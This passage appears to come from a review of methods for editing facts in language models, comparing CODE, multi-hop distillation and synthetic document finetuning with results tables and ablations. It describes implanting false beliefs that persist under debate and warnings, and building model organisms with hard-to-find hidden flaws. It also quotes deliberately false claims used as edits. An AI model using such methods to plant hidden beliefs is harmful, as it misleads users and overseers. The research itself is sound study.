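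During training, Gao and colleagues drop the story from the student's prompt at random with a probability of 0.9, a setting they took from earlier work. The student's prompt therefore includes the story, as the teacher's does, in about one training example in ten, but never at test time.

### Answer-only and reasoning-trace targets

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in two ways on the same questions. With answer-only targets, the reasoning part of the teacher's response is empty, and the student learns to produce only the final answer. With reasoning-trace targets, the student also learns to produce the teacher's chain of thought. Which method works better depends largely on whether the edit is plausible.

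Answer-only training never requires the student to write an explanation. It could teach the student to use the Japanese origin of baseball in a chain of facts, but the student would have little chance to learn about the rulebooks from 1630, except from the one in ten examples whose prompts include the story. A model trained this way might well pass every multi-hop test but be unable to give any specifics when asked why baseball is said to come from Japan.

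Reasoning traces do carry over some of the story, but they also often refer to a news item that was in the teacher's prompt when it wrote them. In one training example, about Mozilla's move to San Francisco, the teacher mentions "the recent news from TechCrunch" and reasons that this information should replace what the model knew before. The student usually has no such article in its prompt, so, taken literally, training on these traces teaches it to cite a source that isn't there.

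Gao and colleagues used LoRA at rank 128, compared with rank 8 in CODE, which gives sixteen times as many trainable parameters for a matrix of the same size. They also trained on all the facts in a dataset together, usually for ten passes over the data. Training Qwen3-32B this way took 0.26 GPU hours per fact on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits and 0.6 on FictBio.

### Synthetic document finetuning

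SDF starts from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*). It uses no teacher, questions or answers. For the false claim about cakes, the universe context includes the oven temperature of 450°F and other bad advice, such as using frozen butter in the batter. A universe context for the cricket edit could describe the documents from the 1790s, the people who took the game to England, and why historians overlooked them.

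A language model condenses the universe context into a list of key facts. For each key fact, it then works through four steps:

1. It lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks.
2. It turns each type into several specific ideas. For the cake claim, one might be a textbook chapter on preheating commercial ovens.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
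4. It criticises and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened the implanted belief. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted the claim they were meant to support, and rewriting repaired them. After they fixed the bug, rewriting still helped, but less.

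Each claim usually has about 40,000 documents, though the number ranged from 10,000 to 80,000. The model trains on them for one pass, as if they were more pretraining text. The loss has the same form as loss₁, with the question removed and y replaced by the document. This training doesn't show the model how to answer questions about cakes, so if it later tells a user to preheat the oven to 450°F, it is applying in conversation a claim it learned only from documents.

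To keep the trained model from bringing up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions, as it otherwise tended to do, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. They left the tag out of the loss so that the model wouldn't learn to write it. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, for 80,000 documents in all. Presumably the model learns to associate the many texts about baking with the tag, and training on the web pages keeps it from bringing up baking in other contexts. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA, on one claim at a time in most experiments.

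SDF documents explain the claim only as far as the universe context does. Slocum and colleagues include supporting background, reasoning in favour of the claim, and some of its implications in theirs. This covers some things a causal narrative need not, but the documents don't have to explain why the answer changed, since it may never have been different in the world they describe.

SDF is no longer used only in experiments with false facts. Anthropic, the AI company where Wang and several co-authors worked, now uses it as one step in aligning its Claude models, training them on documents that fit the constitution it wrote for them.

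### How the procedures differ

| | CODE | Gao and colleagues | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the explanation | One news article with an invented cause | One short news story, with a biography for fictional people | A universe context of several paragraphs |
| Training text | A selected teacher trace, then the student's own responses | Teacher responses to multi-hop questions | Documents of many types, which Slocum and colleagues mix with web pages |
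| Loss | Next-token loss, then KL divergence on the student's text | KL divergence on the teacher's text | Next-token loss |
| Number of texts per fact | One article, and nine student responses per training example | One story, and about 50 to 165 teacher responses | Usually 40,000 documents |
| Is reasoning a training target? | Yes | In one of two versions | No, although documents may contain arguments |

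The procedures also treat the old answer differently. A CODE article must mention England and reject it to pass the check. Gao and colleagues tell Gemini not to name the previous office-holder in FictBio stories, to avoid confusion. In SDF, rewriting removes statements of the true fact, among other faults. The explicit rejection in CODE's articles could therefore account for part of any benefit from training, as it could when the article was in the prompt.

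How closely a test resembles the training also depends on the training procedure. Asking a CODE-trained model why cricket is Australian is close to its training, because it was trained on reasoned answers from a teacher that had the article. Multi-hop questions are close to what the models of Gao and colleagues were trained on, even if the particular questions are new. Both tests are very different from an SDF model's training. The same score can therefore be stronger evidence of internalisation for one model than for another. Comparing scores across papers is riskier still, because the base models differ up to tenfold in size.

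### Methods that supply the fact at answering time

Some other methods combine edited facts with explicit reasoning but give the model the facts again whenever it answers. Reason-KE, by Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), has the model write out a chain of reasoning over edited facts in its prompt, some of which may be irrelevant. CoT2Edit also supplies the edited facts when the model answers. Such methods can be practical, since removing an edit only means deleting it from a list, but they need longer prompts and risk retrieving the wrong fact. Gao and colleagues found that prompts for a similar method, RippleCoT, averaged 775 tokens, against 32 for their own trained model. High accuracy with such methods doesn't show that the model has internalised the facts, because they are still in the prompt.

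## Does the trained model use the new fact in its reasoning?

In most tests, models trained by the three procedures use the new fact to answer questions they haven't seen. How reliably they do so depends on how plausible the fact is and, after some kinds of training, on whether the model writes out its reasoning.

### CODE on multi-hop questions

Li and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with counterfactual facts from MQuAKE and then asked them questions that required chaining two, three or four facts. The edited facts could come at any point in the chain. The table gives multi-hop accuracy in per cent.

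| Method | Llama, 2 hops | Llama, 3 hops | Llama, 4 hops | Qwen, 2 hops | Qwen, 3 hops | Qwen, 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 19.8 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| MEMIT | 10.3 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 31.3 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 31.3 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| EMMET | 18.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 | 34.0 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| CODE | 67.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 75.3 | 71.0 | 75.5 |

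CODE's self-refutation rate was between 4.4% and 11.9%, compared with 22.9% to 57.6% for the four older methods.

This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses the new fact, because standard CODE trains only on single-hop questions.

The scoring is lenient for every method, though, because a model succeeds if it answers any one of three phrasings of a question correctly, as in the original MQuAKE experiments. If success on each phrasing were independent, a model that answered only 37% of phrasings correctly would score about 75% (1 − 0.63³). The phrasings are similar, so a model with that score probably answers well over 37% of them correctly. But users normally ask a question only once, so the score can still overstate how often they would get a correct answer.

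The models also wrote out their reasoning on every question, so the results don't show whether they can combine the facts without doing so.

Much of CODE's lead may come from stating the new fact more reliably, rather than from chaining facts better. On the single facts in the two-hop chains, Llama scored 36.5% after MEMIT and 85.2% after CODE. If a model needed both facts and its chances of getting each right were independent, its two-hop accuracy would be about the square of these figures, or 13% and 73%. The measured values were 10.3% and 67.0%. This calculation is rough because the lenient scoring raises the measured values. But it suggests that these models can chain facts reasonably well when they write out their reasoning, and that their errors after an ordinary edit come mostly from not reliably recalling the new answer.

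On real updates, CODE's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is consistency. The unedited models already did well, and CODE raised two-hop accuracy from 60.8% to 79.3% for Qwen and from 52.3% to 85.3% for Llama. AdaLoRA was about as accurate. On Llama, it reached 84.0% at two hops and 79.5% at three, where CODE reached 70.5%. But its self-refutation rate on Llama was about 17%, compared with 0.5% for CODE on both models.

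### A model can be accurate and still contradict itself

The comparison with CaKE shows most clearly that accuracy and consistency are different things. Li and colleagues used the augmented version of CODE in this comparison, and the figures are again percentages for counterfactual edits.

| Model and chain | Accuracy, CaKE | Accuracy, CODE | Self-refutation, CaKE | Self-refutation, CODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
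| Llama, 2 hops | 69.3 | 79.3 | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama, 3 hops | 61.0 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama, 4 hops | 72.5 | 78.0 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen, 2 hops | 87.8 | 77.3 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, 3 hops | 80.5 | 74.5 | 45.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen, 4 hops | 87.5 | 83.5 | 32.1 | 3.6 |

CODE did better on both measures with Llama. With Qwen, CaKE was more accurate at every chain length, but at two hops it also refuted itself 13 times as often. (The 83.5% accuracy and 1.8% self-refutation in the abstract of the CODE paper both come from this augmented version on Qwen, at different chain lengths.)

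The two measures can differ this much because they use different questions and score the responses in opposite ways. A multi-hop question might ask for the capital of the country where cricket was created, without mentioning England. Multi-hop accuracy uses the model's best response out of three, while the self-refutation rate uses its worst, including responses to the adversarial probes.

In one example from CaKE, the edited Qwen was asked to describe cricket and then choose between England and Australia. It wrote that cricket was created in Australia, but then said the correct answer was England, which it called Australia's neighbour. The same model may well answer "Canberra" to the multi-hop question.

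A low self-refutation rate doesn't show that a model uses a new fact in its reasoning. After EMMET edits with real updates, Llama refuted itself on only 4.2% of edits, but its two-hop accuracy was 52.8%, almost the same as before editing. A model has internalised a fact only if it does well on both measures.

### Realistic edits about fictional people

Gao and colleagues built FictBio, their set of realistic edits, from the temporal part of MQuAKE. They kept only the 382 cases, based on 38 facts, in which Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B knew all the unedited facts and could solve the whole chain with the old answer. Missing background knowledge is therefore probably not why a model fails after the edit.

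They then replaced each new office-holder with an invented person. For example, South Korea's new head of state became Min-jun Choi instead of Yoon Suk-yeol. The model can't have learned from its original training data that Choi holds this office, and it has no knowledge about Choi that would make the appointment seem strange. The remaining edits, such as Google moving its headquarters to New York, use real places but are also plausible.

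The fictional people make the test easier in one respect. Public databases have no facts about Choi's spouse or birthplace, so a question can't easily continue beyond the name, and many FictBio questions end with the edited fact. One asks for the head of state of Toomas Hendrik Ilves's country. Ilves is a former president of Estonia, so the model has to link him to Estonia and then give the new name. The question about cricket and Canberra is harder in this respect because the model has to use the new answer to reach a further fact.

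For this reason, Gao and colleagues also wrote 32 questions that each require two or three new facts. In one, the model has to name the head of government of the country whose head of state is Sebastian I. It must recall that Sebastian I is king of the United Kingdom and that Eleanor Sterling is now its prime minister. Both people are fictional.

Their second main test used MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, except the most implausible ones, such as moving Germany to Africa. It had 341 edited facts and 756 multi-hop questions. They scored each question separately, which is stricter than requiring a correct answer to only one of three phrasings. The table shows Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy (their "portability") in per cent, excluding the 32 questions that involve several new facts.

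| Training | Realistic edits, answering directly | Realistic edits, reasoning first | Counterfactual edits, answering directly | Counterfactual edits, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3 | 3.6 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5 | 83.5 | 23.7 | 27.1 |
| Multi-hop questions, answer-only targets | 93.8 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 43.6 |
| Multi-hop questions, reasoning-trace targets | – | 89.8 | – | 83.0 |

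Accuracy changed little when the researchers rewrote the questions as true-or-false, multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank. Accuracy with reasoning on these versions was 95.6% on FictBio after answer-only training and 82.8% on the counterfactual edits after reasoning-trace training.

These scores are close to those of the unedited Qwen3-32B when its prompt included every required fact: 97.5% on FictBio and 93.5% on the counterfactual edits. By this standard, the trained model has almost completely internalised the realistic edits and largely internalised the counterfactual ones.

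However, ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions, without a story or multi-hop practice, already reached 86.5% on FictBio. The methods differ much more on questions about several new facts. The fine-tuned model scored 36.5% on these when it answered directly, compared with 71.9% for the model that Gao and colleagues trained on multi-hop questions with answer-only targets.

### When writing out the reasoning helps

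When the answer-only model reasoned before answering, its accuracy on the questions about several new facts rose from 71.9% to 99.0%. Across three runs of 32 questions, its correct answers rose from 69 to 95 out of 96. Llama 3.1-70B improved similarly, from 66.7% to 95.8%.

The training never showed the model how to reason with the new facts, but Qwen3-32B could already reason in steps, and training on final answers apparently stored the facts in a form that those steps can use. Once the model writes down that Sebastian I is king of the United Kingdom, a hard question becomes an easy one about the British prime minister. Nothing in the reasoning contradicts the edit either, since countries often change their leaders.

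Training on reasoning traces worked less well for these edits, and the model scored only 58.3% on the questions about several new facts. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model learns steps from the teacher's traces and reuses them where they don't belong. When asked who leads the home country of the band The Fireballs, the model correctly identified the country as the United States. It then noted that the United States is a North American country like the Dominican Republic, a comparison that resembles wording in the teacher's traces, and named the Dominican Republic's new president. A few transcripts like this make the explanation plausible but don't establish it.

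The 99.0% result also depends on teaching all the facts together. When the researchers split the facts into five batches and trained on one batch after another, accuracy stayed above 93% on ordinary multi-hop questions with reasoning but was only 54.2% on the questions about several new facts. People updating a deployed model would normally add facts over time, so 54.2% is probably the more relevant figure for them.

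### When writing out the reasoning hurts

On counterfactual edits, reasoning lowered accuracy instead of raising it. After answer-only training, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model reasoned before answering. Even on direct questions about the edited facts, it fell from 98.6% to 72.3%.

The edits about Harry Kendall Thaw's marriage and Japan's official language failed in this way. Answer-only training makes the new answer likely when the model responds immediately, but it doesn't teach the model what to do when it recalls Japanese, anime and other things it knows about Japan while reasoning. Reasoning traces include examples of how to handle this, and training on them raised accuracy with reasoning to 83.0%.

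Two other results fit this explanation. Llama 3.1-70B writes much shorter reasoning, and its accuracy after answer-only training fell only from 84.8% to 78.3%. Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on direct questions didn't get worse, but it had largely stopped writing out its reasoning when a question involved an edited fact, so it had little chance to run into a conflict.

The fall was also smaller on ReCoE, a benchmark in which the model must compare, count, sort or subtract using edited facts. After training on 3,263 edits, many of them also implausible, the answer-only model scored 78.9% without reasoning and 73.6% with it. Training on reasoning traces again recovered most of the difference, bringing the score to 78.1%.

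Chain of thought helped the edited GPT-J, which rarely combined new and old facts without it. After multi-hop training, Qwen3-32B can combine them without writing out its reasoning, so for absurd edits the extra text mainly gives it a chance to revert from the new fact. The answer-only model would have scored very well on a test that forbids reasoning, but people mostly use such models with reasoning switched on.

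### Using an implanted fact in practical tasks

All of these questions have a short answer that someone could look up. Slocum and colleagues tested SDF models on tasks that are further removed from the fact. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, in four categories of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
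- Earlier events that could have happened but didn't, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

The researchers used three kinds of test. In downstream tasks, the model had to produce something useful, such as the code for the smart oven. Questions about causal implications covered a direct consequence of the claim without mentioning the claim, such as what safety rules about temperature a commercial bakery should have. For Fermi estimates, the model had to make a rough calculation whose result depends on the claim, such as the bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge whether each response fitted the false claim or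 the true fact better, and left out ambiguous responses.

SDF models used the implanted claim in most downstream tasks, except when it was egregious. They also applied it in the more indirect questions. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model wrote code around three of these ratios and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering the effect. However, the task gave a strong hint by mentioning that traders cluster their orders at certain percentage levels. The inverse-cube law even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

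AlphaEdit performed poorly on these tests, although the researchers gave it every statement in the universe context, not just the central claim. The SDF documents were all in English, but the models trained on them expressed the false beliefs just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The results for recent events are weaker evidence than the others because the unedited model often agreed with the implanted claims. The researchers chose real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and implanted claims that these events hadn't happened.

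A model can pass all three tests without having internalised anything. An unmodified Llama with a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) also passed them, using the false claims in its code and estimates. The SDF models differed from it in how they responded to pressure.

### Debate and longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues challenged the models in several ways. In one test, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they gave it a text that supported the implanted claim and asked what was wrong with the text. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

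The models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up. The SDF models mostly kept it, and in the debates they often tried to persuade Claude by citing supporting details from the universe context. For a claim about cricket, these might be the documents from the 1790s. This shows that the models can use the explanation as an argument, but showing that the belief depends on it would require a test like the one about forged documents.

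Egregious claims were again the exception. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The question determines which belief the model expresses, much as with CaKE and cricket.

The researchers also tested whether longer reasoning would undo the training. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, two of them egregious, and used four methods to make the model reason for longer, including asking for up to 30 steps and forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens. They also told it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the model gave the implanted answer. The model switched between the true and false facts partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and when the claim was plausible, it usually switched from the true fact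 to the false one.

When Gao and colleagues trained the same base model only on answers, reasoning halved its accuracy. Plausibility probably explains part of this difference, since many of the MQuAKE edits are absurd. But Slocum and colleagues found that longer reasoning had little effect even on egregious claims. Another possible reason is that SDF documents, like reasoning traces, give the model text that supports the claim and connects it to other knowledge, while answer-only training gives it just a name or a place. The tests also differ, because a model can go wrong at more points in a multi-hop question than in an open-ended question about the claim itself. No experiment has compared the two kinds of training on the same facts, so this remains a guess.

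### How much depends on plausibility

Plausibility matters in all of these experiments, and Slocum and colleagues tried to measure it before training by giving the model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. On most of their tests, this probability predicted how well SDF would work across the 24 claims, with r² values near 0.6 (1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. Someone planning an edit can therefore use the probabilities to estimate in advance how hard it will be.

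When the researchers began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, the model's belief in the implausible claims fell. The notice made little or no difference to its belief in the other claims, although the model interpreted the notice correctly when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Whether the model comes to believe a claim in training seems to depend more on how well the claim fits with what it has already learned than on warnings in the document.

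MQuAKE's counterfactual edits mostly resemble the egregious claims, so CODE scored its 75% on difficult material. The cricket edit is probably easier than most of those.

### What the training damages

Li and colleagues tested general ability after 90 simultaneous edits with real updates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Qwen scored 71.95% before the edits and 71.67% after CODE. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose from 83.55% to 87.26%. They take this rise as a sign that CODE strengthens the model's reasoning, but practice in writing step-by-step responses could also explain it. MEMIT, which includes no such practice, also raised the score slightly, to 84.61%.

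CaKE lowered Qwen's MMLU score to 39.40%, but the score on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, fell only from 80.18% to 78.05%. The CommonsenseQA score would probably have fallen further if CaKE had destroyed half of the model's knowledge. Part of the MMLU drop may have occurred because the edited model no longer answers the questions in the expected format.

General benchmarks can miss damage close to the edit. After Gao and colleagues' counterfactual edits, Qwen3-32B scored between 86.1% and 86.8% on MMLU, compared with 86.8% before. But on questions about neighbouring facts, the answer-only model scored 83.3% when it answered directly and 91.9% when it reasoned first, down from 96.5% before the edits. The FictBio edits did less harm, lowering the score from 97.0% to 90.4% for direct answers and 95.4% with reasoning. Li and colleagues checked for damage with general benchmarks,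 not questions about neighbouring facts, so CODE's effect on those facts is largely unknown.

Adding questions about neighbouring facts to the training data may be a simple way to limit the damage. Gao and colleagues did this in one experiment, using the unedited model's own answers as targets. For the United Kingdom, one question was which river flows through London. Locality rose from 85.5% to 90.1%, and the other scores hardly changed. They tried this only with a model trained on single-hop questions.

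A trained model may also apply the new fact where it isn't relevant. The mistake about The Fireballs is an example, since the Dominican Republic's president was another of the edits. In a similar case, when asked for the head of state of a British writer's country, the model mentioned the new president of Austria, raised the possibility that the user was testing it, and answered King Charles III instead of Sebastian I.

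SDF can have this effect even in conversations about something else. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and received unanimous approval. Before they added the document tags and ordinary web pages to the training, the model might mention Relyvrio when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The additions made such mentions much less common, but the final models still brought up the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs also often revealed the claim. This is a serious drawback for researchers building a model organism whose hidden flaw is meant to be hard to find.

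### Does this hold for larger models?

All the results for CODE come from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Li and colleagues note that larger models may retain their old knowledge more strongly, which would make them harder to edit.

The evidence from the other procedures is more encouraging. Gao and colleagues got good results with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and belief in the claims was at least as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Belief was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained on synthetic conversations because OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't accept plain documents.

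A model's ability to reason at length may be a bigger obstacle than its size. Answer-only training held up better in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the smaller Qwen3, which reasons for longer. Slocum and colleagues stopped their reasoning tests at 1,200 tokens because Qwen3-32B only repeated itself after that. Current models can reason productively for far longer. Slocum and colleagues also expect that developers may eventually train models to question their own beliefs.

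## Is it the causal explanation that helps, or the amount and method of training?

CODE gives the teacher an explanation to read and corrects the student on text the student writes itself. Either could explain why the trained model keeps to the new fact. Li and colleagues tried to find out by removing one component at a time and repeating the two-hop test on counterfactual edits. All figures are percentages.

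| Version | Llama, single facts | Llama, multi-hop | Llama, self-refutation | Qwen, single facts | Qwen, multi-hop | Qwen, self-refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CODE | 85.2 | 67.0 | 6.5 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 5.8 |
| No causal narrative | 36.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning on selected traces only | 20.7 | 5.0 | 21.3 | 27.9 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| On-policy distillation only | 10.9 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 26.1 | 31.0 | 45.4 |

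"Single facts" is accuracy on the individual facts in the chains. Before any edit, it was about 20% for both models, and multi-hop accuracy was 1.5%.

### Training without the narrative

Without the narrative, CODE becomes on-policy distillation of a bare fact. Removing the narrative lowered multi-hop accuracy much more on Llama than on Qwen. Llama's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 14.8%, below its score after AdaLoRA. Qwen's fell from 75.3% to 62.0%, still far above the 34.0% it reached after EMMET, the best of the four older methods. Measured from the 1.5% before editing, training without the narrative achieved about a fifth of the gain from full CODE on Llama and about four fifths on Qwen.

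On-policy training on the bare fact made Qwen better at multi-hop questions than the four older methods did, but Qwen also refuted its own answers more often. Its self-refutation rate rose from 5.8% to 54.4%, compared with between 26% and 31% after the older methods.

The teacher is a likely cause. The student learns to write what the teacher would write next, and an unedited Qwen often contradicts a counterfactual answer it has been forced to give. A teacher with only a bare fact in its prompt probably also contradicts that fact sometimes, and the student would then learn the contradictions along with the fact.

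Without the narrative, Llama mostly failed to learn the new fact. Its accuracy on single facts was 36.9%, and squaring that gives about 14%, close to the measured multi-hop score. The narrative therefore seems to have helped Llama learn the new answer at all, while it helped Qwen keep an answer it could mostly learn anyway. Li and colleagues don't report how often each teacher gave the new answer with and without the narrative, which would show whether the Llama teacher was simply ignoring the bare fact.

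The Qwen result supports the claim that this kind of distillation makes Qwen inconsistent when the teacher has no narrative, which is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model can't safely internalise an isolated fact. They tested the reduced versions of the method only on two-hop counterfactual edits, not on real updates, where an explanation would be easiest to find. They also give no margins of error, and they may have tuned the learning rates for the full method, which would put the reduced versions at a disadvantage. Still, reversing the direction of the KL divergence changed multi-hop accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the much larger gaps in the table are unlikely to be noise.

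### Training without one of the two stages

Fine-tuning on the selected traces alone brought multi-hop accuracy to only 5.0% on Llama and 11.0% on Qwen. The teacher wrote those traces with the full explanation in its prompt, so training on explanatory text was not enough.

Li and colleagues blame exposure bias. But Llama's accuracy on single facts rose only from 20.3% to 20.7% after this training, which suggests that the training had hardly any effect. The stage uses one selected trace per question, and CODE uses it only to prepare the student for the corrections, so more fine-tuning might have worked.

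On-policy distillation alone did somewhat better, at 12.0% and 31.0%. It also seems to have damaged Llama, whose accuracy on single facts fell to about half its level before the edit. Llama's self-refutation rate of 0.9% in this condition means little, because it covers only the few edits that succeeded.

Each stage does poorly alone, but together they reach 67.0% and 75.3%. Because the stages depend on each other, their separate contributions can't be summed, and the "fifth" and "four fifths" above only describe what happened without the narrative.

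Other experiments show that a model can learn a fact well without any on-policy stage. For example, Gao and colleagues' multi-hop training worked well even though their students trained only on text the teacher had written.

SDF has no on-policy stage either, but it uses far more text. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the false claim typically emerged with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (one to five million tokens). The full set of 40,000 has about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

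CODE's on-policy stage needs much less text, at most 130,000 tokens per edit if each edit takes 720 student responses of up to 180 tokens. The models, facts and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but on-policy correction appears to reduce the amount of text needed to internalise a fact, though it isn't required.

### Stories against bare facts

Gao and colleagues varied the text and the training questions separately, so their experiment is more informative than CODE's removals. The teacher's prompt contained either a background story or only the fact. The training questions either asked for the fact directly or required it as a step towards another answer, and the number of questions per fact was about the same. The table gives Qwen3-32B's multi-hop accuracy (%) on counterfactual edits.

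| Training questions and text | Answer-only targets, answering directly | Answer-only targets, reasoning first | Reasoning-trace targets, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, bare fact | 28.8 | 15.8 | 3.6 |
| Direct questions, story | 36.0 | 41.8 | 60.8 |
| Multi-hop questions, bare fact | 77.0 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| Multi-hop questions, story | 89.0 | 43.6 | 83.0 |

When the model answers directly, training on multi-hop questions helps far more than training on the story. The questions add about 50 percentage points, and the story adds 7 to 12.

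The story matters more when the model reasons before answering. It adds about 27 points after answer-only training and 57 to 79 points after training on reasoning traces. With reasoning, multi-hop practice adds almost nothing unless the model trains on traces from a teacher that had the story.

Llama 3.1-70B, which Gao and colleagues trained only on answers, showed much the same pattern. With bare facts, multi-hop practice raised its accuracy from 32.0% to 72.0% when it answered directly. After multi-hop practice, replacing the bare facts with stories raised its direct accuracy from 72.0% to 84.8%, but raised its accuracy from 31.7% to 78.3% when it reasoned first.

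For realistic edits, the story makes no difference when the questions are easy and the model doesn't write out its reasoning. After multi-hop training, Qwen3-32B scored 95.2% on the ordinary FictBio questions with bare facts and 93.8% with stories. This is an exception to Gao and colleagues' claim that stories are always beneficial. When the model reasoned before answering, the story raised its score from 81.7% to 94.4%, and from 72.9% to 99.0% on the questions that need several new facts.

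Stories also help little when the training method is weak. Gao and colleagues used the same stories with in-context editing (ICE), an earlier distillation method that trains on direct questions, answers and the text the model writes after them. Without reasoning, multi-hop accuracy on counterfactual edits was 18.0% with stories and 16.0% with bare facts.

### Teachers that doubt a bare fact

The worst results in the table, 3.6% and 4.0%, come from models trained on reasoning traces based on bare facts. These models often couldn't even state the new answer. After multi-hop training of this kind, Qwen3-32B correctly answered only 2.2% of direct questions about counterfactual edits and 10.5% of those on FictBio.

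Gao and colleagues found a plausible reason in the training data. One edit makes the fictional Cassandra Vane the head of New York City's government. Given only that fact and her biography, the teacher wrote, "That's probably a fictional scenario", named Eric Adams as the real mayor, and then followed the edit because the user had told it to. Given the edited fact that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam, the teacher wrote that this conflicted with its own knowledge and again complied only because of the instruction.

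A student that trains on such traces learns to treat the fact as something a user has asked it to assume. One student was asked who heads the government of the place where the publisher Grove Press has its headquarters. It correctly identified the place as New York City, but then wrote, "I don't recall any mayor changes in NYC recently", and answered Eric Adams. Another student, trained on direct questions, named Vane when asked about the city's government, though it called the information possibly fictional. It also answered Adams to the question about Grove Press.

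The teacher writes much less guarded traces when its prompt includes a story. This fits CODE's results on Qwen, where removing the narrative reduced consistency much more than accuracy. In both cases, the text may help mainly by leading the teacher to produce better examples for the student to copy.

But the comparison is confounded by a difference in the student's prompts. In both conditions, the teacher's prompt includes a notice that the new information supersedes what it knew before. In the training examples that Gao and colleagues print, this notice is part of the text usually dropped from the student's prompt in the story condition, but it stays in the bare-fact condition. The bare-fact student therefore trains mostly on prompts that mention a fact "given above" but don't contain it. It could have learned to use the new fact only when it sees the notice, which is absent at test time.

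This can't be the whole explanation. Answer-only training with bare facts has the same mismatch, but after that training Qwen3-32B still answered 98.0% of direct questions about counterfactual edits correctly when it didn't reason first. The mismatch may matter more for reasoning traces, though, because they often discuss the notice. Rerunning the bare-fact condition with the notice hidden from the student would show how much the mismatch matters.

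Sceptical traces can't be the whole explanation either, because the story still raised accuracy with reasoning under answer-only training, which never shows the student a trace. A teacher that is less likely to accept Swedish as Japan's official language will give "Swedish" a lower probability, and the student may learn some of this difference from the probabilities alone.

### The same explanation in other forms

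Slocum and colleagues ran several experiments in which they kept the explanation the same and changed something else. In the most relevant one, they generated 40,000 texts each time but varied the number of different prompts used. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the universe context, so they contained the supporting evidence and reasoning in much the same form.

Variety in the training texts made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved results on indirect tests, such as estimating a quantity that depends on the claim. So even 40,000 statements of a claim with its supporting reasons don't produce the best generalisation. Texts that apply the claim, such as a recipe, a maintenance manual or an insurance report, seem to teach the model something that repetition doesn't. Multi-hop questions may help for the same reason,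 because they also make the model connect the fact to many other things.

Two other comparisons point the same way:

- Plain expository text that argued for the claim worked less well than varied documents with the same total number of tokens.
- AlphaEdit didn't improve consistently when the researchers gave it many more rewordings of each statement in the universe context.

However, more training on the same text can help. When Slocum and colleagues restricted the weight changes to rank 1, one pass over the documents implanted the claims much less well than at the usual rank of 64, but ten passes restored strong belief. For plausible claims, they could also use far fewer distinct documents if they repeated those documents to keep the amount of training constant. But for one egregious claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

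None of this tests whether a causal explanation is necessary, because the paraphrases and the varied documents all came from a universe context that included supporting reasons.

### What else a causal narrative contains

Besides giving a cause, a CODE article states the new answer, rejects the old one, makes clear who or what the subject is, runs to about 300 words and reads like news. Removing the article removes all of these, so Llama's drop in accuracy doesn't show what the causal explanation contributed.

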